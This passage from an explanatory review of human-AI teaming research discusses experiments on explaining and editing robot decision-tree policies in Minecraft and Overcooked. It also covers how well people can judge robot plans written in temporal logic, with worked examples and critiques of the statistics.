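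The two experiments also involved different people doing different tasks. The researchers left the freeze-and-ask test out of the second experiment because interruptions would have disrupted the building, so it is unclear whether players who were busy with the house understood the tree as well as the people who had only watched.

### Higher ratings for the same robot

After each build, participants rated the robot and the team. Compared with no explanation, the full tree raised ratings of the robot's intelligence, its positive traits as a teammate, how close people felt to it and how well the two worked together. The status phrase significantly raised only the closeness rating. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, even though explanations had affected their speed differently.

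The result for trust was narrower. People trusted the robot more with the tree than with no explanation, but only when the display left out the robot's inference about the player (the partial-information condition). The comparison included 15 people, and the overall test for trust (F(2,28) = 3.55) corresponds to a p-value of about .04. Trust was one of ten scales analysed, so one result at that level could easily be due to chance. In their discussion, Paleja and colleagues write that all users found the robot with the tree more trustworthy, which goes further than their analysis supports.

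The robot's policy was the same every time, so the higher ratings cannot reflect a more capable robot. They also don't show better-calibrated trust, since the robot's reliability never varied. The researchers had tuned the robot to be helpful, and they measured building time, not whether people noticed poor choices. Participants could steer the robot by changing their own actions, but they couldn't edit its decision tree. A later experiment with a cooking game did let participants edit the tree.

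### The cost of reading during a task

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful robot would do, so they learned little from the explanation and it distracted them from building. Suppose a player looks at the display 30 times during a build, and that reading a status phrase takes one second while following a tree takes four. The player would spend 30 seconds in total on the phrase, or 120 on the tree.

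| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by knowing the robot's plans | 90 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Net effect of the status phrase | 60 seconds faster | 10 seconds slower |
| Net effect of the full tree | 30 seconds slower | 100 seconds slower |

The table uses the same time saving for the phrase and the tree to keep the arithmetic simple. The tree could save more time because it also helps with projection, but it would be the better display only if it saved over 90 seconds more than the phrase.

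The mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study stayed the same while people decided, but the Minecraft robot keeps acting while the player reads its decision tree. The highlighted branch may therefore be out of date by the time the player has finished reading it.

The experts' better times with partial information fit this account, because they had less to read. But the workload questionnaire doesn't support it, since participants didn't report significantly more workload with either display than with none. Brief distractions might not show up in a questionnaire completed after the build, but to show that reading caused the delay, the researchers would have needed to record where people looked and for how long.

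The National Academies distinguish display transparency, which gives people a real-time understanding of an AI system's actions, from explainability, which gives them the logic behind those actions in retrospect. The status phrase provides display transparency and the full tree provides both, though a player in the middle of a build may need only display transparency. The teammate could show the phrase during the task and the tree before or after it, but Paleja and colleagues did not test this.

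An explanation can fail to improve teamwork for reasons other than reading time. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) analysed results from 279 people playing a game in which an agent had to work out which of several stations the player was heading for and bring the right tool. The agent used a simple probability rule, not a neural network. Whenever the player moved away from a station, the agent multiplied that station's probability by 0.05, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to one. If four stations began as equally likely and the player moved away from two, each of the other two would rise from 25 to about 48 per cent.

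One group saw the stations that the agent still considered possible, a second could call up this information with a button, and a third never saw it. The groups did not differ significantly in steps taken (p = .965), time taken (p = .928), reported workload or satisfaction. The score counted steps, so pausing to read should not have lowered it. The display more likely failed to help because players already knew their own destination and could see which way the agent was moving.

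Amitai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the display improved how people perceived the collaboration. They base this on written answers: 36 per cent of the group without the display expressed confusion about the agent, and 49 per cent of those who always saw the display described deliberately trying to influence the agent. ChatGPT identified the themes in these answers, and one of the researchers checked them. This is weaker evidence than the ratings in the Minecraft experiment, particularly as the satisfaction scores showed no difference.

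### When a rule is worth learning

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) proposed limits on when a machine-learned rule helps people do a task themselves. They call the range between these limits the cognitive window. They learned the rules with inductive logic programming, which searches for a logic program (a set of if-then rules) that fits given examples. The system was purely symbolic, so the rules did not explain a neural network.

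The researchers define an explanation's effect as people's accuracy after studying it minus the accuracy of people who learned from examples alone. The first limit of the window concerns how much people can learn. A set of rules will make people perform worse, they conjecture, if it belongs to a larger space of possible rule sets than people can search. They put the largest manageable space at

B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

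Here n is the number of rules that everyone in the group can understand, m is the number of templates a rule can follow, p is the number of basic concepts and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. Each rule has one conclusion and up to j conditions, so it has up to 1 + j places, each filled by one of p concepts. In the experiment, m was 4, and p and j were both 2, so there were 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules. Two rules give 32² = 1,024 possible sets, four give about a million and seven give about 34 billion.

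The second limit is the mental effort of applying the rules, which Ai and colleagues estimate by counting the symbols a person would process while working through them. A noughts-and-crosses board, for example, counts as ten symbols, one for the board and one for each square. If applying the learned rules takes as much effort as working out the answer from the basic rules of the game, the explanation should bring no benefit.

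To test the idea, the researchers disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which a player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had produced no consistent effect, which they attributed partly to adults already playing well. The system learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. These rules refer to pairs, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty:

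- **One move:** complete a line.
- **Two moves:** create two pairs while the opponent has none, so that the opponent can block only one.
- **Three moves:** create exactly one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, and reach a position that the two-move rule can win.

The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, all with middling scores on a first test. During nine practice questions, both groups saw the correct moves, and one group also saw written and visual explanations based on the rules. Everyone then took a second test without explanations.

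The explanations improved performance on two-move wins (p = .028), worsened it on three-move wins (p = .005) and had no significant effect on one-move wins. This matches the cognitive window. The two-move strategy can be written as two rules and saves effort. The three-move strategy needs seven when written out in full, more than people could absorb. The one-move rule only describes what a player would do anyway.

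The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used written answers from the same experiment to estimate how many rules people could understand. Their estimates were two rules for the online participants and four for a small group of students. A stronger test would measure the limit in one group and use it to predict the results in another.

The window explains only part of the Minecraft results. The second limit fits the experts, who could probably guess the robot's next job without working through its tree. But that limit predicts no benefit, and the experts got slower. The slowdown would have to come from reading the explanations during the task, which the Island Game avoided by removing them before the test. For novices, a single tree with two questions per branch is short, but those with full information also had a second tree to follow, and one of the two changed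 from phase to phase.

Teaching a strategy in parts may help when it is too large to learn at once. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught beginners to sort objects by weight. People understood the task better if they learned to merge two sorted groups before learning to sort, rather than after. A robot's builders could likewise introduce its decision trees one phase at a time before the work begins.

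Shorter wording may also help, although the evidence is tentative. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), 144 people learned to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in a circuit. They received no explanation, a short one from an expert or a longer one from language models. Both explanations were based on rules from a logic program. Across all participants, the explanations had no significant effect on this task or on two related ones.

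Among the 56 people who had done well on the first test question, the short explanations improved performance on circuits compared with no explanation (p = .046) and with the longer ones (p = .038), which were no better than none. This is another split that researchers explored afterwards, and the result is the opposite of the Minecraft one, because here the stronger performers benefited. However, they had studied the explanations before the test and did not have to read them while working.

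## An Overcooked teammate whose decision tree people can edit

Players in the Minecraft experiment could read the robot's decision tree but not change it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people edit the decision tree of an AI teammate in a cooking game. Editing raised scores in one of two kitchens, while seeing the tree without being able to edit it brought no measurable gain. In the other kitchen, a neural teammate that people could not read or edit did better than the edited trees.

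The game, Overcooked-AI, is a common test of human-AI teamwork. Two players fetch ingredients, cook soups and deliver as many as they can before time runs out, and they share one score. The researchers made both players move at the same time so that the AI's speed wouldn't decide the result.

They first showed why someone might want to correct a neural teammate. In one kitchen, the efficient strategy is to pass ingredients across a central counter. When a person tried this with a publicly available neural agent, the agent stood still for about 80 per cent of the remaining game and the team scored nothing. When the person instead did what the agent did, and each walked round the kitchen to fetch their own ingredients, the team scored 40. These are only single demonstrations, but they illustrate how a player could adapt to the agent without having any way to tell it to do something else.

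### Training a decision tree like a network

The editable teammate learned its tree by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn higher scores. Neural networks suit this method because a small change to a weight slightly changes the output, so an algorithm can calculate which changes would help. Moving a threshold in an ordinary tree either changes nothing or flips a decision, which *SPOT* (2025) gives as a reason why tree policies are hard to optimise.

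A differentiable decision tree gets round the problem by replacing each yes-or-no answer with a number between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of facts about the situation, w holds a weight for each fact, b is a threshold and α sets how sharply y changes around that threshold. The node takes one branch with probability y and the other with probability 1 − y. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) explains that multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching each leaf, and that the tree's output blends all the leaves.

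Suppose a node gives a weight of 3 to "a soup is ready" and 2 to "the agent is holding a dish", with b = 4 and α = 1. If both are true, the sum is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and y is 0.73. If only the soup is ready, the sum is −1 and y is 0.27. The output is therefore above 0.5, towards yes, only when both are true. The algorithm can tune such nodes gradually, but a tree of them is hardly easier to read than a neural network.

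Researchers make the tree readable by "crispifying" it, so that each node keeps only its most heavily weighted fact and answers yes or no. In the example, the node would keep "a soup is ready" and test whether 3 is greater than 4, so it would always answer no. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that converting a tree after training can change its behaviour and make it perform worse, and introduces a method that converts it during training instead. The agent acts on the crisp tree, so people read the policy itself rather than a surrogate, while the algorithm calculates adjustments as if the tree were still smooth.

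Paleja and colleagues used this method with 13 yes-or-no facts, such as what each player was holding. Each leaf gave probabilities for whole actions, such as getting an onion, and a route planner handled the walking. Small trees learned poorly, so the researchers began with 256 leaves and pruned afterwards. Without changing what the agent does, pruning removed questions that could have only one answer, like the one in the example, and questions that an earlier node had already settled. It left one of the 255 questions in the first kitchen's tree and two in the second's, so the trees had two and three leaves.

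### What people could change

An invented tree of about this size, leaving out the probabilities:

```
Is the agent holding an ingredient?
  yes -> put it in the pot
  no  -> Is a soup ready?
           yes -> serve the soup
           no  -> get an onion
```

A player who wants soups that mix onions and tomatoes could replace the last line with another question:

```
           no  -> Does a pot already contain an onion?
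                    yes -> get a tomato
                    no  -> get an onion
```

The editor let players add or remove questions, choose which fact a question tested, and change the actions at the leaves and their probabilities. A tree could be up to four questions deep, which allows 16 leaves. Players edited between rounds without a time limit, so unlike the Minecraft players, they did not have to read the tree while playing.

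### Five teammates in two kitchens

The researchers assigned 50 people at random to five groups of ten:

| Teammate | What the player saw between rounds | Changes to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | The tree and the editor | Made by the player |
| Self-updating tree | The updated tree | Made by the AI |
| Visible tree | The tree | None |
| Hidden tree | Nothing | None |
| Neural network | Nothing | None |

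All four tree groups started with the same policy. The self-updating AI fitted a model to the player's recent moves, trained with that model for five minutes and kept its old tree unless the new one was better. The neural teammate used Fictitious Co-Play, a method that trains an agent with many partners of different skill levels so that it can work with unfamiliar ones. Its 96 training partners came from early, middle and late stages in the training of 32 agents.

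Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen and tried to get the highest score they could in the last round. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a barrier separates the players, so they have to pass items across. In the Optional Collaboration kitchen, they can work separately, but a mixed soup earns 50 points and a single-ingredient soup earns 30.

The trees started at a disadvantage. With the simulated partners from training, the tree averaged 315 points in Forced Coordination and the network averaged 403. In Optional Collaboration, the tree averaged 171 and the network 295. The researchers wrote two simple scripts for Optional Collaboration. A pair of scripted agents that shared ingredients scored 408, and a pair that worked separately scored 306, so neither model had learned a strategy better than working separately.

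### What editing achieved and what viewing did not

Showing the tree gave no measurable benefit over hiding it in either kitchen. This is the study's cleanest test of the explanation itself, because both groups played with an identical policy. But with ten people per group, a standard test would miss a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations one time in five, and smaller differences more often, so the experiment can rule out a very large benefit but not a moderate one.

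There was also little to explain, since a player might work out a two-leaf policy just by watching it. And where a leaf assigns probabilities to several actions, even someone who has memorised the tree can't be sure what the agent will do next. A richer description may be more useful. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people work with an AI agent on a fast-paced surveillance task. Those who had read documentation about the agent, including how it made decisions, adopted sophisticated team strategies soonest. But the documentation made them risk-averse, which kept them from high scores.

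Editing did help in Optional Collaboration. In the last round, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than people who could only view it. Their scores also rose significantly over the four rounds (p < .01), but so did the scores of the group with the self-updating tree. The groups with static teammates did not improve significantly, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains. Changes to the policy seem to have helped, whether people edited the tree or it updated itself.

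In Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly over the rounds. The group with the neural teammate had higher best scores than every tree group, including the editors (p < .001). Most editors did not turn the weak starting tree into a very good teammate, but several did, beating the neural group's highest score in the third or fourth round.

The editor may be part of the reason. Its usability ratings averaged 58 (SD 28), with some people rating it above 75 and others below 35. People who already knew decision trees improved more over the rounds in Optional Collaboration (p < .01) and scored higher at the end. Most participants studied engineering, so the general public might struggle more. Paleja and colleagues suggest letting people describe changes in ordinary language. *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025) tested this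 with ten people, who typed requests that a language model turned into changes to a robot's cleaning plan. Everyone used the same system, so the experiment can't show whether typing works better than editing.

People's trust did not depend on being able to read the policy. In Optional Collaboration, they trusted the neural teammate more than the hidden tree and the self-updating tree (both p < .05), and rated the neural and editable teammates similarly. In Forced Coordination, ratings did not differ significantly between groups, even though the neural teammate scored highest. The study didn't measure whether people noticed particular mistakes, so although a higher score after editing shows that the policy improved, the player may not have diagnosed what was wrong with it.

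### The explanation and the weaker policy underneath

The neural teammate's success is little evidence about whether explanations help, because it also had a better policy. Players saw no explanation of either the neural teammate or the hidden tree, yet the neural teammate's best scores were higher in both kitchens (p < .05 in Forced Coordination and p < .001 in Optional Collaboration). Comparing the neural teammate with the editable tree mixes two effects, because players with the editable tree started with a worse teammate but could improve it. In Optional Collaboration, the difference between these two groups was not significant, so editing may have made up for much of the poor start.

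Measuring the value of editing separately would have required an editable tree that started out as strong as the network. Editing that tree might have raised the team's scores above those of either group, or it might have helped less, since a weak policy has obvious flaws to fix and a strong one is easier to damage. People who edited the tree also spent extra time thinking about their teammate, which may have helped them regardless of their edits.

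The gap in starting scores does not show that trees make poor policies either. The tree trained with one partner and the network with 96, and each starting score came from games with partners used in that agent's own training. Two scripted agents following a few fixed rules also scored 408 together in a kitchen where the network scored 295, and no group in the experiment came close to 408. That is another reason to doubt that trees make poor policies, although the researchers did not test the script with a human partner.

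Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether trees that are easier to read perform worse. Yang penalised nodes for spreading their weight over many facts. On a small wine dataset, this cut the effective number of facts per node from 8.9 to 1.5 and accuracy from 100 to 93.9 per cent. On images of handwritten digits, it cut the number from 45.3 to 9.1, and accuracy rose from 92.3 to 94.6 per cent. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), trees that imitated a neural controller came closer to its performance as they gained questions, but they also took longer to read. *ReShap* (2026) reports a tree that outperformed a neural policy in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. In its human study, 50 people worked out the tree's actions and rated their trust in it, but did not edit it.

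### Trees written by a language model

In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) largely closed the gap in Overcooked-AI with a method called Co-π-tree. They had the language model GPT-4o write a tree instead of training one from scratch. One part of the tree predicts what the partner is doing, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's action, much as the Minecraft robot's two trees did.

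GPT-4o turns the tree into Python code, which plays the game with a simulated partner. The model then reads a log of the game, picks the branch that seems to have lowered the score the most and proposes a fix. The method keeps a new tree only if it scores at least as well as the best so far, and repeats the cycle ten times. In one kitchen, an empty-handed agent went for a dish whenever a soup was ready, even if another pot still needed onions. Fixing this and two other branches raised the average score from 160 to 187.

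The researchers tested the finished trees with unfamiliar AI partners in five kitchens, playing both roles in each. Co-π-tree scored higher than all eight rival methods, six neural and two that consult a language model during play, in eight of the ten settings. It beat all six neural methods in nine settings, and one of them, Fictitious Co-Play, in all ten. Its clearest failure was in one role of the Forced Coordination kitchen, where it scored 35.6 and the best neural method scored 61.3. Zhang and colleagues think the tree had adapted to one partner's habits for passing items, which didn't suit other partners.

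A readable policy can therefore perform at least as well as a neural one in this game. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tree format, because the prompts gave GPT-4o the rules of the game and example situations, and a hand-built program turned each chosen action into movements, while the neural methods used their own interfaces. The scores also can't be compared with those in Paleja and colleagues' experiment, which used different scoring and a different game length.

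Zhang and colleagues also had 20 volunteers play with the agents. The full method had the highest average score in all five kitchens, ahead of versions that either made no prediction of the partner's behaviour or made one but did not use it directly. The appendix describes the instructions, at least five practice rounds and the games, but no stage at which volunteers saw or edited a tree. The language model made all the repairs. The human results therefore show that people can play well with a tree-shaped policy, but they do not show that being able to read it helps.

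Editing one of these trees could also be harder than editing the tiny trees in the earlier study. The refined example that Zhang and colleagues print has nine rules for predicting the partner and about a dozen for choosing an action. Each line is readable, but several rules can apply to an empty-handed agent at once, so an editor would need to know which takes precedence to predict the effect of a change.

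### Other experiments with editable policies

If the tree is only a surrogate, editing it changes nothing unless the edit reaches the network. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that carries edits over to the network, for predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. It explains a neural network with a tree that gives the same answer in about 97 per cent of cases. When someone writes a new tree, the system builds a network from it. Each question becomes a pair of neurons, one for yes and one for no. Let p and q be the answers to two questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then max(0, p + q − 1) represents "and", because it equals 1 only when both answers are yes, and min(1, p + q) represents "or". The new network can then learn from data like any other, and the system draws an updated tree from it.

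Forty-three people read the tree, edited it alone, or edited it with an AI that suggested better thresholds and structures. The researchers had trained the original network on one part of each dataset and derived a guideline tree from another part. They gave everyone the guideline tree as background knowledge so that people had a reason to disagree with the network.

| Average result | Read only | Edited alone | Edited with AI help |
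|---|---|---|---|
| AI's income predictions anticipated, tree in view | 77% | 88% | 92% |
| AI's house-price predictions anticipated, tree in view | 62% | 90% | 88% |
| AI's heart-disease predictions anticipated, tree in view | 74% | 93% | 94% |
| AI's accuracy on the network's original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

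Editing can make an AI more predictable and more agreeable to the person editing it while making it less accurate. Editors anticipated the AI's answers better than readers did (p < .0001), but they were predicting rules they had written themselves. Their edits also discarded much of what the original network had learned, which lowered accuracy on its own kind of data by 19 percentage points when people worked alone. The gain on the guideline's data is less conclusive, since the overall difference between the groups was not significant and the editors could copy from the guideline. Chen and colleagues note that editing can reinforce users' mistakes when they lack knowledge of the subject.

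Letting people test their changes in the editor may reduce this risk. Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, asked 60 people to program a simulated robot for tasks such as setting a table. The robot ran a behaviour tree, a program that checks conditions and runs actions in order, with fallbacks when something fails, so its policy was again not neural. An AI assistant combining a language model, a planner and search algorithms suggested trees. Users could run any tree in simulation and see its score before accepting it, whereas people editing the Overcooked teammate's tree had to play another round to see what their changes did.

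On a scale where 100 was the best result any participant achieved, people with the full assistant averaged 91.1, the assistant alone 88.1 and people without it 30.2. The three-point advantage over the assistant alone was significant (p < .001), which makes this a small case of complementary performance. But the assistant's solo runs used goals that the participants had set, so people contributed to those results too. As in the Overcooked experiment, people who were familiar with this kind of tree did better.

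Some participants still declined a suggested tree that solved the task, believing they could do better themselves, and then failed to find a solution. This underreliance occurred even though they could check the suggestion by pressing a button. Versions of the assistant without its planner or language model often gave poor suggestions, and one user wrote that after bad advice "you don't trust it again". Styrud and colleagues conclude that an assistant needs to earn people's trust before they will make full use of it.

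## Checking robot plans written in temporal logic

The Overcooked teammate's tree shows what the agent will do in a given situation. A temporal logic formula only limits what a robot may do over time, and the robot's planner can choose any plan within those limits. Anyone approving the formula before the robot starts must therefore judge every plan it allows. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to do this for a simple game, and on average they judged 45 per cent of the formulas correctly.

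### How to read a temporal formula

Ordinary logic joins statements with "and", "or" and "not". Temporal logic adds operators for when a statement has to be true:

- **Always p:** p is true at every moment.
- **Eventually p:** p is true at one moment or more.
- **p until q:** q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every moment before that.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) applies these operators to a sequence of steps, using statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the door is open". Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities, such as position or speed, and adds time bounds. For example, *eventually[0,6] (speed = 0)* requires a robot to be at rest at some moment in the next six seconds, and *always[0,6] (speed = 0)* requires it to stay at rest for all six.

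This invented example is a much simplified game of capture the flag. The blue robot B has to reach the flag F without entering the square of the red player R, who never moves. Blue moves one square up, down, left or right per step, and its plan ends at the flag.

```
row 3    .  .  .  .  .
row 2    .  .  R  .  .
row 1    B  .  .  .  F
column   1  2  3  4  5

(row ≤ 2) until[0,6] (column = 5 and row = 1)
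```

The formula is easiest to translate from the right. "Column = 5 and row = 1" is the flag's square. The bounds [0,6] mean that blue must be on that square at some step from 0 to 6. "Row ≤ 2" must be true at every step before then. Together, they mean that blue reaches the flag within six steps and stays out of the top row on the way.

Researchers call such formulas interpretable because each symbol has a fixed meaning and anyone who knows the notation can put them into words. Some write the formulas by hand as instructions for a planner, and others use software to infer them from recorded behaviour. Siu and colleagues quote an inferred formula that translates roughly as: if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then v_y stays at 3.31 or above from 473 to 490; otherwise, y drops below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491. Each part is clear, but it is hard to tell what behaviour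 the formula describes, let alone whether that behaviour is safe.

### Why one good plan proves little

The capture-the-flag formula does not guarantee a win, but someone who checks only the obvious plan could miss this. That plan satisfies the formula by going straight along the bottom row, and it wins in four steps. The formula also allows blue to move up to row 2, walk through the red player's square and come down again, which takes six steps and loses. Blue has 18 plans that satisfy the formula, and nine of them pass through the red player's square.

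Changing the deadline changes the verdict:

| Deadline | Plans allowed | Losing plans allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0 | 0 | Invalid: no plan can satisfy it |
| 4 steps | 1 | 0 | Valid: every allowed plan wins |
| 6 steps | 18 | 9 | Invalid: blue can follow it and lose |

Finding a winning plan shows only that blue can win. To approve the formula, a person must be sure that no plan it allows loses, and the formula doesn't list those plans. One losing plan is enough to reject it, but the person has to think to look for one. Translating the formula correctly doesn't help much with either task, because the red player doesn't appear in it.

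A computer could check all 18 plans instantly, and machine-checked proofs can establish that a robot's plans obey a formula. But people still have to judge whether the formula matches what they want, particularly when they have never written that down precisely.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues' game had the same structure, except that blue also had to carry the flag home. Participants saw a map and an STL specification, chose one of the three verdicts in the table above, and rated their confidence. The verdicts were valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy the specification, and invalid because the specification allowed blue to lose. The specifications represented rules a robot might receive or learn, and the study did not use a neural network.

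Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60, after a tutorial and practice questions with feedback. They earned money for each correct answer. The specifications came as raw formulas, indented English text, or decision trees. Most participants came from the general public, but the researchers also recruited from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Thirteen participants counted as familiar with formal methods.

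The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33 per cent, but half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50 per cent.

Format made no significant difference. The English version replaced every symbol with words, so unfamiliar notation can't be the whole problem. Participants still tended to prefer the English version, and several wrote that seeing the symbols spelled out helped. Complexity made no significant difference either, but the specifications were all fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols, and there was a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex ones.

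The validity of the specification mattered most. People were usually right about valid specifications (p = .001, d = 0.82, where d is the difference in standard deviations) but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose (p < .0001, d = −1.12). This bias toward approving specifications leads to overreliance in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a winning plan and stopped when they found one, as someone might after spotting the straight route to the flag. They also cite evidence that people take longer to process negative statements and avoid the effort of doing so. The experiment did not record how people reached their answers, so it can't separate these explanations.

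People's confidence barely predicted whether they were right. They were more confident when they were right (p = .005), but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (familiarity and score had a correlation of 0.28), but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. That group had only 13 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in their confidence between correct and wrong answers.

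### Claims of interpretability without tests

Siu and colleagues also searched a research database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social science to support their approach. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors, though one search can't cover a whole field. Siu told MIT News that the claim might be true in a restricted sense but "not for anything close to practical system validation".

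Later work has begun to include tests. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic*, Luo and Liu (2024) split long formulas for teams of robots into a hierarchy of shorter ones, and report a user study in which people found complex tasks easier to understand in that form. But understanding a task is easier than ruling out every bad plan, as the flag example shows.

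### What people misread in the formulas

Some errors come from misunderstanding the operators themselves. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies these errors. The work began after two of its authors attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They and their colleagues surveyed students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before.

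When translating formulas into English, the students got 23 to 24 per cent wrong and the researchers 15 per cent. Translating English into formulas was much harder, with error rates of 47 per cent for students and 28 per cent for researchers. Someone trying to correct a robot by rewriting its specification may therefore spot a problem but write a formula that doesn't fix it.

People had particular trouble with "until". In everyday English, "keep the motor on until you reach the destination" suggests that the motor then goes off, but in LTL, *motor on until at destination* allows it to keep running after arrival. Other people missed that the robot has to reach the destination at all. Half of one group of students and nine of the 11 in another made that mistake at least once when reading formulas. Someone who read the capture-the-flag formula this way would think it allowed blue to wander around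 the lower rows for ever.

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". A formula without it applies only to the starting moment, so a robot given *if a person is near, stop* would have to follow that rule only at its first step. People also expected "eventually" to refer to the first time something happens. When asked to specify that a red light is on in exactly one state, some wrote that eventually the light is on and then stays off. A light that flashes ten times before going out for good also satisfies that formula. Two formal methods researchers made this mistake.

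These participants did better than those in the capture-the-flag experiment, but they had training in LTL and much easier questions. In the questions that involved plans, Greenman and colleagues showed one run (a single sequence of states) and asked whether it satisfied a formula, whereas Siu and colleagues asked about all possible runs. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier data and found signs of the same approval bias, because people had more difficulty with runs that broke the formula than with runs that satisfied it.

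A later set of surveys, reported by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, compared the three tasks again:

| Wrong answers | Judging one run | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, mostly at a symposium on temporal logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Students after lectures on temporal logic | 3% | 16% | 25% |
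| Students who had only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows are not directly comparable. Within each row, judging a run was easiest, partly because it is a yes-or-no question that people can get right by guessing. This result still suggests avoiding the difficulty by showing people what a formula allows instead of asking them to work it out.

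### Drawing example runs

Siu and colleagues proposed asking people to choose the valid specification from several, so that they aren't tempted to approve the only one they see. They also proposed showing example runs beside the specification, rearranging specifications into forms that are easier for people to read, and training people to look for broken rules, as auditors do.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, 2024) tested a version of the example runs with 55 people. Participants decided whether a specification guaranteed that a robot would reach its goal without coming too close to an opponent. The temporal operators appeared as English words, and participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Again, the study involved no neural network.

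Before answering, two groups had to draw runs that followed the specification. They needed three winning runs to call the specification valid, or one losing run to call it invalid. In one of these groups, software rejected any run that broke the specification. A control group answered without having to draw runs.

| | No drawing | Drawing | Drawing with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 62% | 66% | 67% |
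| Average time | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, even though drawing roughly doubled the time people spent. After the researchers excluded eight people who had given up, each group had at most about 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point gain. All three groups beat the 50 per cent expected from guessing, by margins similar to the 12 points in the earlier study.

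The drawings help to explain why the exercise achieved so little. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the runs people drew broke the specification. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn runs that followed it than people who correctly rejected it. Someone can understand the rules, draw three winning runs and still be wrong because they never considered a fourth run that loses. Some of the people who correctly rejected a specification did so because of a run that it didn't allow.

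Unlike the earlier experiment, this one found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications. The approval bias may therefore depend on the experiment's design. Two of the three groups had to do more work to approve a specification than to reject it, which could have offset the bias. Removing the third answer may also have had an effect.

Hurley and colleagues also made the task harder on purpose by writing their specifications only in map coordinates. A rule such as "always stay more than 2 squares from the opponent" would have made the answer obvious. Real specifications could include such rules, so people might do better if the vocabulary matched what they cared about, but neither experiment tested this.

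### Letting the computer choose the runs

People who draw their own runs tend to draw ones they have already thought of. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could instead search for edge cases, runs that barely satisfy a specification, and show them to the person. Other researchers have built tools that pick runs to find out which of several formulas a person means.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, describe a tool called PICK. A language model turns a request in English into several candidate formulas. PICK takes two of them, generates runs that one allows and the other forbids, and asks the person whether each run is acceptable. The answers eliminate candidates until one or none is left. In a user study, people with essentially no knowledge of linear temporal logic needed a median of eight answers when there were three candidates and 13 when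 there were nine. Prasad, Austen and colleagues report that PICK worked significantly better than showing people the candidate formulas, and that it helped catch cases where no candidate was right.

This turns the choice among specifications that Siu and colleagues proposed into a series of easy checks. In the flag example, a plan that goes through the red player's square separates the six-step formula from the four-step one, and anyone looking at the map would reject it at once. But eight of the other six-step plans are harmless detours. A person who saw only one of those would accept it, which would eliminate the four-step formula and leave the six-step one, which allows blue to lose. The result therefore depends on which runs people see, and they never see a run on which all the candidates agree, even if the candidates are all wrong about it.

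Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, do without the initial list. Their program searches up to millions of formulas, but the teacher, a person who knows what the robot should do, never has to read one. The teacher only labels runs as acceptable or not, and can also choose to answer questions in ordinary language.

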